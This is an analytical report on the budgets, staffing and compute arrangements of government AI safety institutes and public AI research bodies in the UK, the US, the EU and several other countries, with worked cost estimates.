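Until 2026, DSIT was responsible for AISI's budget and the national computing programme. Andy Burnham disbanded the department after becoming prime minister in July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). He also set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance and invited the AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to Coleman and Lawrence's *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. The page on AISI's website with its directors' late-November letter still describes the institute as part of DSIT.

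When the British government moves a function between departments, the budget normally moves with it, so AISI did not need new funding just because DSIT no longer existed. The £120 million followed three months later, so the reorganisation probably did not reduce AISI's funding. However, DSIT made the plan for £60 million a year, and its successors can revise it.

They have some reason to look for savings. Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, reported that departments must cut their capital budgets by 1% to pay for defence, with a further 1% cut from 2027-28 to 2029-30. Jonathan Reynolds, whose new department, BIST, is now responsible for science, told MPs that part of the defence money had to come from the former DSIT budget. AISI is exposed because research counts as capital. If it bore an equal share of the combined 2% cut, it would lose

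£60 million × 2% = £1.2 million a year,

the full cost of eight or nine technical staff. Over three years the loss would be £3.6 million, only 3% of the additional £120 million. Departments don't have to spread cuts evenly, however, so AISI could lose more than this or nothing at all.

The division of responsibilities between departments could matter more than the cut. When one department was responsible for both AISI and the national computers, a single secretary of state could settle disputes over priority. If the two end up under different ministers, AISI may need a formal agreement that guarantees it a minimum number of GPU-hours.

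AISI's political standing, at least, has not suffered. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and the next day he read a committee of MPs two passages from their message. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), both passages concerned the speed of AI development and the danger of losing control of it, and neither mentioned staff or computing. Burnham then proposed that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies.

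If AISI supplied those experts, its main cost would be staff, since they could do much of their work on the companies' own machines. Twelve experts at £139,000 each would cost about £1.7 million a year, before travel and security clearance. AISI could afford that under almost any version of its new budget, but it would have to find twelve people able to inspect a leading AI company and willing to work for a civil service salary.

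## How does the US testing center divide its budget?

CAISI has far less money than its British counterpart, but its parent agency, NIST, has published more detail about how it would spend an increase. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the center in 2026, and the White House requested about $27 million for 2027. In NIST's breakdown of the increase, 32% goes to pay and benefits. Compute isn't listed separately, but the categories that could directly fund it total at most 42%.

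### The money for 2026

The 2026 spending agreement gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. Of this, "up to $10,000,000" was for the center, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. But NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the center's existing base budget as $11 million, which is $1 million above that limit. NIST does not explain the difference, which may come from the rest of its AI budget.

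The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' IT projects, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The loan covers 2025 and 2026, so IFP counts $5 million of it in each year and puts the 2026 budget at $15 million. NIST records a $4.3 million transfer in 2025 for "IT modernization" from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund. This may be the first part of the loan, but NIST does not label it that way.

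The 2027 request of $27 million is 145% more than the $11 million base and 80% more than the $15 million that IFP counts. The second increase is smaller because part of the new money would replace a loan that was due to run out.

An agency's spending in a given year can also differ from its appropriation. In 2025, NIST had $51.0 million for AI work and committed $38.2 million, or 75%. It had 81 authorized AI positions but 67 full-time equivalents. NIST could carry the rest of the money over, and it expected to commit $70.0 million in 2026, more than its new appropriation of $56.0 million. These figures cover NIST's whole AI program, of which the center is about a fifth.

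### Is the 2027 request $27 million or $28 million?

NIST's budget submission adds $16 million to the $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. Two months later, *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gave the new total as $28 million.

The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a hearing briefing, reports that NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. Of that increase, $16.053 million is for the center and $0.947 million is an adjustment for rising costs across all of NIST's AI work. The presentation seems to have added the full $17.0 million to the center's base, which probably explains the difference. The better figure is therefore $27.053 million, or about $27 million.

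The center's increase is the only program increase in NIST's request. It would cut quantum research by $29.5 million, biotechnology by $20.4 million and basic measurement science by $52.9 million.

Congress has not settled the center's amount for 2027. The House committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). That bill gives NIST's laboratories $725.4 million (Gates and Szakal), which is $3.8 million below the request and $118.5 million below 2026. The laboratory total does not determine the center's share, which Congress set for 2026 in the explanatory statement published with the final agreement. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had a draft of its own bill ready on 12 November.

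The two chambers have not yet agreed, so NIST is operating under a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The center therefore can't yet count on any of the $16.053 million.

### What the increase would buy

NIST breaks down the $16.053 million increase by object class. Only the last column of its table, which shows this increase, is specific to the center. The columns for the existing budget cover about $207 million for AI, quantum and biotechnology research together. In the table below, the final column is an interpretation based on the usual meaning of each class.

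| Object class | Increase ($ million) | Share | Could it include compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 5.083 | 32% | No |
| Research and development contracts | 2.963 | 18% | Only if the contractor supplies it |
| Other services from outside government | 2.132 | 13% | Yes, such as cloud services or model access |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 1.918 | 12% | Yes, such as electricity, data links and some rentals |
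| Equipment | 1.833 | 11% | Yes, such as servers |
| Grants | 0.829 | 5% | Only if the recipient buys it |
| Goods and services from other federal bodies | 0.579 | 4% | Yes, such as time on another agency's machines |
| Operation and maintenance of equipment | 0.336 | 2% | Yes |
| Supplies | 0.266 | 2% | Small parts at most |
| Travel, transport and printing | 0.114 | 1% | No |
| Total | 16.053 | 100% | |

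Five of these lines could pay for compute that the center buys itself:

2.132 + 1.918 + 1.833 + 0.579 + 0.336 = $6.798 million, or 42% of the increase.

Adding research contracts, grants and supplies raises the total to $10.856 million, or 68%. This is an upper limit because it assumes that outside researchers spend their entire contracts and grants on machines, which is unrealistic. At $2 per GPU-hour, the lower figure of $6.798 million would buy 3.4 million hours, enough to run about 388 GPUs all year. That is 7% of the number in Isambard-AI.

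The amount for compute must be below $6.8 million, because the same five lines also cover laptops, secure rooms, security specialists and repairs. If, for illustration, half of the money went to compute, that would be $3.4 million, or 21% of the increase. NIST's table is also consistent with a figure close to zero.

The $1.918 million for communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges would raise that line by an unusual 33% across the three fields, although the increase adds only 8% to their combined budget. The line had already more than doubled, from $2.7 million in 2026 to $5.8 million in the 2027 base. NIST's proposed cuts to quantum and biotechnology research do not reduce it. Rented computing or electricity for new machines would explain this pattern, but so would a change in how NIST divides shared network costs.

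### Thirty-four posts, or 25 people for a year

The request includes 34 new positions but only 25 full-time equivalents, because NIST assumes that posts will be empty for a quarter of the first year while it recruits. It therefore reduces the salary total from $4.95 million to $3.71 million. Benefits then add 37% to that.

In the second year, if all 34 people are in post, pay and benefits would cost

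$4.95 million × 1.37 = $6.78 million,

which is $1.69 million more than in the first year. If the center's increase stayed at $16.053 million, the share going to staff would rise from 32% to 42%. The center could cover the whole difference by not repeating the first year's $1.83 million of equipment spending. However, accelerators that the center buys in 2027 would then have no replacement fund, and a growing cloud bill would compete directly with salaries.

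The first-year estimate is optimistic. The US budget year began on 1 October, so the new staff would have to start on 1 January, on average, to provide three-quarters of a year's work. That is very unlikely because funding was still undecided in early December, so some of the first year's salary money will probably be left over.

Most of the posts are for people who would use a lot of compute. NIST lists five AI research scientists, four research engineers, five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking, along with other technical staff. Only one post is for a standards architect, and five are for managers, analysts and administrative support. The technical posts pay $143,913 or $169,279, and NIST later has to compete with offers from AI companies.

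In return, NIST promises to publish more evaluations of leading models.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reports without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Over five years, the center would publish 54 reports instead of 23. If the extra $16.053 million continued every year, each of the 31 additional reports would cost about $2.6 million. That figure overstates the cost of a report, because NIST assigns only $5 million of the increase to research and published evaluations. The other $11 million is for rapid testing of new American and foreign models, including for threats to national security. The number of reports is also a weak measure of what the center achieves, because a short test with a low token budget counts as much as a thorough one. A manager short of compute could meet the target by testing less carefully.

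### The Institute for Progress model

IFP has published the most detailed outside estimate of what the center needs. It interviewed members of leading evaluation organisations, listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives the center, and estimated the cost of two versions. A limited center that runs basic tests and writes baseline standards would cost $26 million a year, while a fully equipped one that could carry out all of its tasks would cost $84 million.

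The model starts with staff. IFP takes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to get a full cost of about $350,000 per technical employee. It adds 10% for other overhead. Contracts and grants are then 10% of staff plus overhead, and compute is 8%. If every employee costs $350,000, as the model assumes for simplicity, the total is

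staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = staff × $454,300.

Working backwards from IFP's totals gives these amounts.

| | Limited center | Fully equipped center |
|---|---|---|
| Implied number of staff | 57 | 185 |
| Staff cost ($ million) | 20.0 | 64.7 |
| Other overhead ($ million) | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants ($ million) | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Compute ($ million) | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Total ($ million) | 26.0 | 84.0 |

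Compute is 6.8% of the whole budget in both versions, since the 8% applies only to staff and overhead. It comes to $30,800 per employee, which at $2 per GPU-hour pays for fewer than two GPUs running all year.

The $350,000 may also include some computing costs. IFP based its multiplier on the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries, excluding grants and contracted services. Those operating costs would still include ordinary equipment and electricity, so some machines may be counted as staff spending. The amount for AI computing is probably small, because most NIST laboratories buy instruments rather than accelerators.

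Total costs per post are similar in the two plans, at $472,000 in NIST's increase and $454,300 in IFP's model, but IFP's standard salary is 34% above the average for NIST's 34 new posts. Paying all 34 at IFP's rate would add about $2.3 million a year, including benefits, which is more than NIST's entire equipment line.

### Is 8% enough for long tests?

Computing costs for evaluations depend mainly on how many tests the center runs and how long each one is. Budgeting a fixed percentage for compute means assuming that these costs rise in line with staff. The hypothetical test described earlier would cost $20,000, or $200,000 with ten times the token budget, and would need no extra staff.

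If the center tested 20 models a year in four subjects, such as hacking, biology, chemistry and hidden backdoors, it would run 80 tests. At $20,000 each, they would cost $1.6 million, which even the limited center could afford. At $200,000 each, they would cost $16 million, almost three times the compute budget of the fully equipped center. If IFP's other costs stayed the same, the total would rise to about $94 million, and compute would make up 17%.

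These test costs are hypothetical, but they show where the budget model could be wrong. IFP wants evaluations to run "continuously and at scale", and says that finding an AI model's best performance takes repeated experiments with different tools and instructions. It also expects engineers to spend the first years building tests and later years running them, which should increase the compute used per employee. IFP's assumption that finished tests can last many years before they need major updates looks doubtful, because new AI models keep solving old tests. A center that had to keep building harder tests would need more staff as well as more compute.

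An 8% share might be enough, because developers often give the center free access to their models and other federal agencies own large computers. Much of the work in IFP's plan also needs little computing. Of the $52.0 million the plan assigns to four groups of tasks, $10.2 million is for sharing findings, negotiating international standards and working with industry. An 8% share is therefore plausible if others supply most of a center's compute, but too low if the center has to pay for its own long tests.

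IFP has a weaker argument for a much larger budget. It calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on the center if it devoted the same share of government spending to testing as the UK does, but the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on how much the government spends overall.

### Other proposals to enlarge the center

Several members of Congress want to establish the center in law and authorize its funding. However large the authorization, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

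The *American Leadership in AI Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in April 2026, would authorize $10 million for 2027. It would direct NIST to draw on computing resources from industry, universities, non-profits and other government laboratories, which would keep the center's own budget small. The bill would also require a summarized budget for the center every year, which could reveal how much it spends on compute.

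Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the amount "insufficient". He offered but withdrew amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. He conceded that nobody yet knew how much money the center needed, and expected a better estimate before the full House considered the bill. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher amount but did not want the argument to endanger the bill.

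Obernolte has also worked with Representative Lori Trahan on a broader draft bill, *The Great American AI Act*, which would put the center into law alongside other AI rules. Roll Call reported that the draft would override many state AI laws. Combining these measures could win the center more supporters, but it ties a fairly uncontroversial budget to the much harder dispute over state laws.

| Proposal | Amount per year | Status in early December 2026 |
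|---|---|---|
| 2026 spending agreement | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| Lieu's bill | $10 million, 2027 only | Authorization, introduced in April |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million | Authorization, approved in committee in June |
| IFP's limited center | $26 million | Outside estimate |
| President's 2027 request | $27 million | Requested, Congress undecided |
| IFP's fully equipped center | $84 million | Outside estimate |
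| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | Withdrawn in June |

Obernolte's $20 million is less than the president requested for 2027. His $100 million would pay for IFP's fully equipped center and the $16 million of long tests described above, leaving nearly $6 million.

Others have asked for more money without naming a figure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations, including IFP, wrote to House appropriators in April to ask for funding above the 2026 level. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has also called for a larger budget, according to ABC News.

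IFP suggests several ways to raise money for the center without waiting for a new appropriation, and they suit different costs. The Commerce Department's fund for one-off expenses could buy a computing cluster but would be a poor way to pay permanent staff. Other agencies could pay the center to run evaluations for them, or lend it employees. NIST could also move money from its laboratories, since IFP estimates that about 70% of their account is flexible. That would be hard on the laboratories in 2027, when the White House and the House committee want to cut their total funding. Congress could also create a NIST Foundation to accept money from philanthropists and companies, though the center would depend partly on donations from an industry it tests.

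### Why did the reports stop?

Reports are the only output for which NIST promised a specific number, and the center has stopped publishing them. Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News. The budget alone does not explain the change, because Congress had not cut the center's appropriation and NIST expected the center to produce four reports in 2027 even without a funding increase.

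A new director of the center lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the acting director. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more money.

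Lack of money may still have contributed. People have left, and a small team that has to test new models quickly for other agencies may have little time to prepare results for the public. Some results may also be classified or contain companies' secrets. But publishing a report costs little compared with testing the model. If the obstacle is a missing director or a White House decision, the full $27 million from Congress might still not lead to any reports.

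## How do the European Union and other governments equip their safety institutes?

The EU AI Office, which enforces a law and tests AI models, had 145 staff in July 2026, about a quarter of them in its AI safety unit. The Office buys some technical work from contractors, and it is still unclear where it will get its compute. Other governments have mostly set up smaller bodies that depend on the staff and computers of existing laboratories.

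### Who works at the EU AI Office?

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It supervises the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from these developers, obtain access to their models for evaluation and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

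Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported a Commission official's breakdown of the AI Office's 145 staff. The AI safety team had 38 people, the regulation and compliance team had 34, and the rest of the Office, which also promotes AI research and the use of AI in industry, had 73. Other counts of the safety team differ slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gave 36. Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had told the European Parliament that the team had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

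Several outside experts think the unit is much too small. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models proposed 100 full-time equivalents for the safety unit. Pour Demain, a think tank, wanted at least 160 people supervising such models by 2030. For the short term, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI advised Soares to concentrate the few enforcement staff on the handful of companies with the most capable models. That would make a team of 38 more credible, though each of those companies has far more people building its models than the Office has checking them.

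The Commission asked for more staff because the Office was about to get more work. In November 2025 it proposed putting the Office in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of those in very large online platforms and search engines. EU governments gave the law their final approval in June 2026. The Commission's cost estimate, published by the Council of the European Union, puts the extra work at 53 full-time equivalents. Fifteen would come from the Office's existing staff and 38 would be new. The estimate for 2026 and 2027 together is

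€9.167 million for staff + €1.688 million for administration + €1.000 million for operations = €11.855 million.

Staff costs therefore make up 77% of the total. Most of the staff would be contract agents, who, along with a few experts on loan from national governments, would cost an average of about €101,000 a year each. The rest of the staff money appears to be for five permanent officials at €188,000 each. Even if the entire €500,000 annual operational budget went on compute, it would rent only about 33 accelerators year-round, at $2 per GPU-hour and an assumed $1.15 to the euro.

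The Commission planned to pay for most of this in 2027 by moving €6.283 million from the Digital Europe budget line for AI projects to the programme's administrative line. The same sum would rent about 410 accelerators for a year. Parliament and the member states must approve the move, so the new posts were still uncertain when enforcement began. On 31 July, Fortune (2026) described the expansion by 38 people as already under way, but Soares had reported the day before that it still depended on the 2027 budget. Forkast later reported that the Office was recruiting about 40 contract agents, including technology specialists and lawyers, with a deadline of 8 September. These may be largely the same jobs, so adding the two figures would probably overstate the Office's growth.

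### Buying expertise from contractors

The Office has also sought outside technical help through a tender worth €9.08 million, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of its six lots cover particular types of risk, such as chemical and biological weapons, and the sixth covers software for testing agents. Digital Europe is funding the work, and bids were due in August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). By February 2026, the consultancy Technopolis Group had announced its part of the work in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*. Its part covers sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI.

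The tender is large compared with the safety unit's payroll. If the unit's 38 people each cost €101,000 to €188,000 a year, the annual payroll is €3.8 million to €7.1 million. If the contracts are spread over three years, they would add about €3 million a year, or 30% to 44% of the combined cost.

The Office can avoid the cap on permanent posts by contracting out work. But it still needs people who can write the specification and judge the results, and a contractor's staff may take what they learn to their next client, which could be an AI company. The Office has held a workshop on this problem and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

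Developers bear some of the cost. The code of practice requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and to give the Office any resulting reports. The staff and computing for these tests come out of the companies' or evaluators' budgets, not the Office's. This gives a regulator an advantage over a purely voluntary testing center. The advantage is small, however, unless the Office can tell a thorough report from a weak one, which again takes skilled staff and sometimes a repeat of the test.

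### Where will the Office get its compute?

*Regulating AI Agents* criticized the Office's compute strategy as unclear in March 2026 and kept the criticism in a version revised after June. The AI Act gives no clear guidance on this strategy. Commercial cloud services may also be unsuitable for some tests, because evaluators can have privileged access to a powerful model or use sensitive data.

The enforcement powers that began in August help the Office get access to models. The Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos, and Virkkunen said before August that access would become mandatory where necessary. Even with access, the Office, like AISI, still has to pay for long tests and needs accelerators to test downloadable models.

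Three projects in 2026 could reduce the need for a cluster:

- The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity. It would test models for developers and support the Office's regulatory work. The European Commission expects it to be operational in 2027.
- The plan also includes a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, due by the end of 2026. Users will bring their own access to models and pay their own costs. The Commission does not intend it for checking whether models comply with the AI Act.
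- In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office sought experts' views on embedded evaluations, which probably means tests that outsiders carry out inside a developer's own systems.

Only the evaluation capacity is likely to bring new computing for work on the AI Act, and it would serve third-party evaluators first. The EU also co-owns several large supercomputers, but none of these three announcements reserves time on them for the Office. The criticism from March therefore still largely holds.

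The Office may not have needed much compute so far, because early enforcement has relied more on questions than on tests. The Office calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. This work takes staff time and hardly any compute. The same newsletter describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They pointed out that the strictest rules rest on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. If the Commission agrees, the Office's need for compute could grow quickly.

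### Three ways to organise an institute

Outside the EU, the UK and the US, governments have often found it easier to create an institute than to equip it. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation, but were weaker on technical safety and evaluation. The researchers used only public information, so they would have missed any testing that governments keep secret.

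In its National AI Plan of December 2025, Australia promised A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute, a central team within the industry department that was to open in early 2026. Australian governments usually give the cost of a new measure over four years. If that applies here, the institute would have about A$7.5 million a year, roughly 6% of AISI's planned £60 million.

When a new model appears without warning, the managers of a central team can tell staff to drop other work and start testing the same day. What the staff learn also stays in the institute. But the institute has to recruit everyone itself, and long tests would quickly use up A$7.5 million.

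France chose to coordinate existing laboratories. It announced its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 and gave it no separate legal structure. The prime minister's national security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it. Four public bodies do the technical work: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. Their budgets already pay for most of the staff and equipment the institute needs.

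Japan's institute is also a coordinator, though it has its own office inside a public IT agency. It had about 30 staff in late 2025 and works with government ministries and national research laboratories. India's institute is the most dispersed of the three. The government announced it in January 2025 as a hub that would give projects to universities and other partners. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission's safety programme. The government had approved ₹204.6 million (a little over $2 million) for that programme over five years, while the mission's compute programme got about ₹45.6 billion, 223 times as much. Safety researchers can apply to use the compute programme's subsidised accelerators, so the safety budget does not have to pay for a cluster.

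This arrangement is cheap and quick to set up, and it gives an institute access to specialists it could not afford to hire. But those specialists have other jobs. A measurement laboratory with its own customers may not be free in the week when a government wants an urgent test, and a coordinator without much money of its own can do little more than request one.

Canada relies heavily on grants to outside researchers. When it launched its institute in November 2024, the government announced C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. CIFAR, a research charity, runs a programme that pays independent researchers, many of them at universities, while the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. Funded researchers can use university and national clusters, so the institute does not need to own one. Grants suit slow, uncertain research on making AI systems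 safe but, as with AISI's grants, they are of little use for urgent tests.

Few institutes follow only one model. AISI is a central team that also makes grants, and the EU AI Office combines a central team with contractors.

### What the published figures cover

In this table, "not given" means that the source for that row has no figure. All budget amounts are announced or approved sums, not actual spending.

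| Institute | Money and period | Staff | Compute | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million in early funding, period not given | 145 (July 2026) | No clear plan | Central team with contractors |
| Australia | A$29.9 million, probably over four years | Not given | Not given | Central team |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | Not given | Borrowed from universities and national facilities | Fund, with some government research |
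| France | No separate budget given | Borrowed from four public bodies, number not given | Borrowed from the same bodies | Coordinating office |
| India | ₹204.6 million over five years, for the whole safety programme | Not given | Bought through a national scheme at subsidised prices | Coordinating office |
| Japan | Not given separately from its host agency | About 30 (late 2025) | Not given | Coordinating office |

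The EU figure comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Neither it nor the UK taskforce's £100 million is a yearly budget. The current payroll gives a better idea of the Office's size. At the costs per person used above, 145 people would cost between €14.7 million and €27.3 million a year.

Ranking these institutes by total budget would be misleading, even with every figure in dollars per year, because the totals can include grants and omit borrowed staff and free computing. Suppose a member of staff costs €100,000 at each of two hypothetical institutes. The first announces a budget of €10 million and spends €6 million on grants, €3 million on 30 staff and €1 million on compute. The second announces €3 million and spends €2 million on 20 staff and €1 million on compute. It also has 40 people on loan from ministries, which still pay them, and €2 million worth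 of free time on a national cluster, so it has 60 people and €3 million worth of compute in total.

The second institute has twice as many people available to test models as the first, 60 against 30, and three times as much compute, even though the first looks more than three times as large. The second institute's full resources are worth €9 million, compared with €4 million for the first excluding the grants. Excluding them would be unfair to the first institute, though, in a comparison of how much safety research each government supports.

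It can be hard to decide whom to include in a count of the EU's staff. The AI Office's count of 145 staff excludes its contractors' workers and the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Each member state also has authorities that enforce parts of the AI Act. In a draft law of September 2025, Germany proposed 100 full-time equivalents for its national body, more than the AI Office had in its safety and compliance teams combined.

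## How do public AI research institutes divide their money?

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, spent 54% of its money on staff in 2024-25, 25% on grants and about 1% on running computers. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, spent only 7% on staff in 2025-26, because other organisations employ most of the people it pays for. Neither owned a large computer. Canada's institutes may become an exception, because the federal government is paying for computing clusters at two of them.

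### The Turing's accounts

The Alan Turing Institute is a charity whose members are five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Its income in the year to 31 March 2025 was £49.0 million, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25*.

| Source of income | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research councils | 22.7 | 46% |
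| Trading and investments | 16.6 | 34% |
| Research partners | 9.5 | 19% |
| Donations | 0.2 | under 1% |

Most of the trading income, £14.4 million, came through a subsidiary that works with the UK's defence and security agencies. The Turing spent £58.1 million in the same year and covered the £9.2 million deficit from its reserves.

| Spending | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31.49 | 54.2% |
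| Grants to other institutions | 14.65 | 25.2% |
| Other direct costs of research, events and fundraising | 8.25 | 14.2% |
| Computer running costs | 0.65 | 1.1% |
| Other support costs, such as rent and legal fees | 3.09 | 5.3% |
| Total | 58.13 | 100% |

The Turing employed an average of 433 people, at a cost of about £73,000 each. That is roughly half the estimated cost of an AISI researcher, partly because only 144 employees worked directly in science and innovation. Another 175 supported them, and 98 worked in operations. The Turing's pensions also cost less, with employer contributions at 9% of pay, compared with about 29% in the civil service.

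The £650,000 for running computers was slightly less than the Turing spent on legal fees. At $2 per GPU-hour and $1.33 to the pound, it would rent about 49 accelerators all year, even if none of it went on office systems. The true figure for compute could be higher, because project teams may have recorded cloud bills among the £8.25 million of other direct costs. If all of that money had gone on compute, the share would be

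(0.65 + 8.25) ÷ 58.13 = 15%.

This is an extreme upper limit, since the same money also paid for workshops and conferences.

The balance sheet is better evidence that the Turing owns no computing cluster. Its fixed assets were worth £4.1 million, and 83% of that was a new software system for running the organisation. Fixtures, fittings and equipment were worth £0.5 million, and the Turing bought only £126,000 of them during the year. It treats purchases below £5,000 as ordinary expenses, which would keep many laptops off the balance sheet but not a cluster.

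### What £100 million of core funding pays for

In May 2024, EPSRC awarded the Turing £100 million of core funding over five years. The yearly amount rises from £18 million in 2024-25 to £22 million in 2028-29. The grant pays for core operating costs, including rent for the Turing's offices in the British Library.

The first year's £18 million was equivalent to 31% of the Turing's spending, or 57% of its staff costs, so the institute still depends heavily on project grants, partners and defence work. Core funding is valuable mainly because the trustees can redirect it. In 2024-25 they moved £5 million from general funds into new research programmes, which they could not have done with money a partner gave for a specific project.

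A £10 million computing cluster would take more than half of the Alan Turing Institute's £19 million core funding for 2025-26. The institute also had £11.1 million of free reserves in March 2025, but its policy was to keep at least £9.2 million, so it could put only £1.9 million of them towards a cluster.

Turing researchers who need hundreds of accelerators therefore have to use a partner's computers, rent computing time or apply for time on national machines. The first stage of the AI Research Resource, which paid for machines at the universities of Cambridge and Bristol, cost £250 million, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). That is two and a half times the Turing's core funding for five years. The Turing's accounts don't value outside computing time separately, so the 1% it spends on running computers is a poor guide to how much compute its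 researchers use.

### Canada's new clusters

Canada has three national AI institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Vector gets its money from the federal government, the province of Ontario and industry sponsors, according to its *2024-25 Annual Report* (2026). On 31 March 2025, Vector had C$21.6 million in cash and C$25.1 million in short-term investments. Together these made up 93% of its current assets, which it expects to use or turn into cash within a year.

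An institute with such a balance may still be unable to afford a cluster. The Turing also had £28.4 million in cash and short-term investments, largely because many funders pay grants in advance, but it had already promised much of that money to particular projects. Vector may be in a similar position.

Vector and Mila are instead getting separate public money for machines. *Grants and Contributions*, from the federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, lists an agreement with Vector, running from 2025-26 to 2028-29, to add a computing cluster for researchers and industry. The department has a matching agreement with Mila. If the institutes own these clusters, their accounts will include large machines and several years of depreciation, unlike the Turing's. Comparisons with the Turing would still need care, because Vector and Mila will partly be acting as computing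 facilities for outside users.

Mila has also received a C$36 million grant from the Quebec government for research and talent. Some of its money for staff and for computing therefore comes from different governments under separate agreements, which probably makes it hard to move money between the two. Both institutes will need money for electricity, operators and eventually new chips after the federal agreements end.

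### A funder with few staff

ARIA had the equivalent of 81.5 full-time staff in March 2026. Its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026) gives actual spending for two years, during which its first research programmes grew quickly.

| | 2024-25 (£ million) | Share | 2025-26 (£ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 16.5 | 54% | 128.5 | 84% |
| Staff | 6.4 | 21% | 10.4 | 7% |
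| Other running costs | 7.7 | 25% | 13.3 | 9% |
| Depreciation and disposals | 0.1 | under 1% | 0.1 | under 1% |
| Total | 30.7 | 100% | 152.3 | 100% |

The share of ARIA's spending that went to staff fell by two-thirds in a year when its staff costs rose by 61%, so a falling staff share doesn't necessarily mean that an organisation is cutting jobs. ARIA spent £2.1 million per staff member, compared with £134,000 at the Alan Turing Institute.

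ARIA gives most of its research money to outside organisations and lists it by programme. Its programme on mathematics for safe AI cost £14.6 million in 2025-26, but the accounts don't show how much of that went to mathematicians and how much to computing. By value, 38% of ARIA's awards went to universities, 28% to non-profits, 21% to companies and 12% to public bodies, but any of these recipients could spend the money on staff or computing.

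If a quarter of ARIA's research money went on pay, labour, including ARIA's own staff, would account for 28% of its total spending. If three-quarters did, the figure would be 70%. ARIA's accounts alone don't show which is closer, so an analyst would have to ask for the budgets of individual awards.

Because research counts as capital in the UK, nearly all of ARIA's spending, including pay and rent, falls under a capital limit. In 2025-26, £152.1 million of its spending counted as capital, but it bought only £238,000 of equipment and furniture. Its fixed assets were worth £302,000 at the end of the year.

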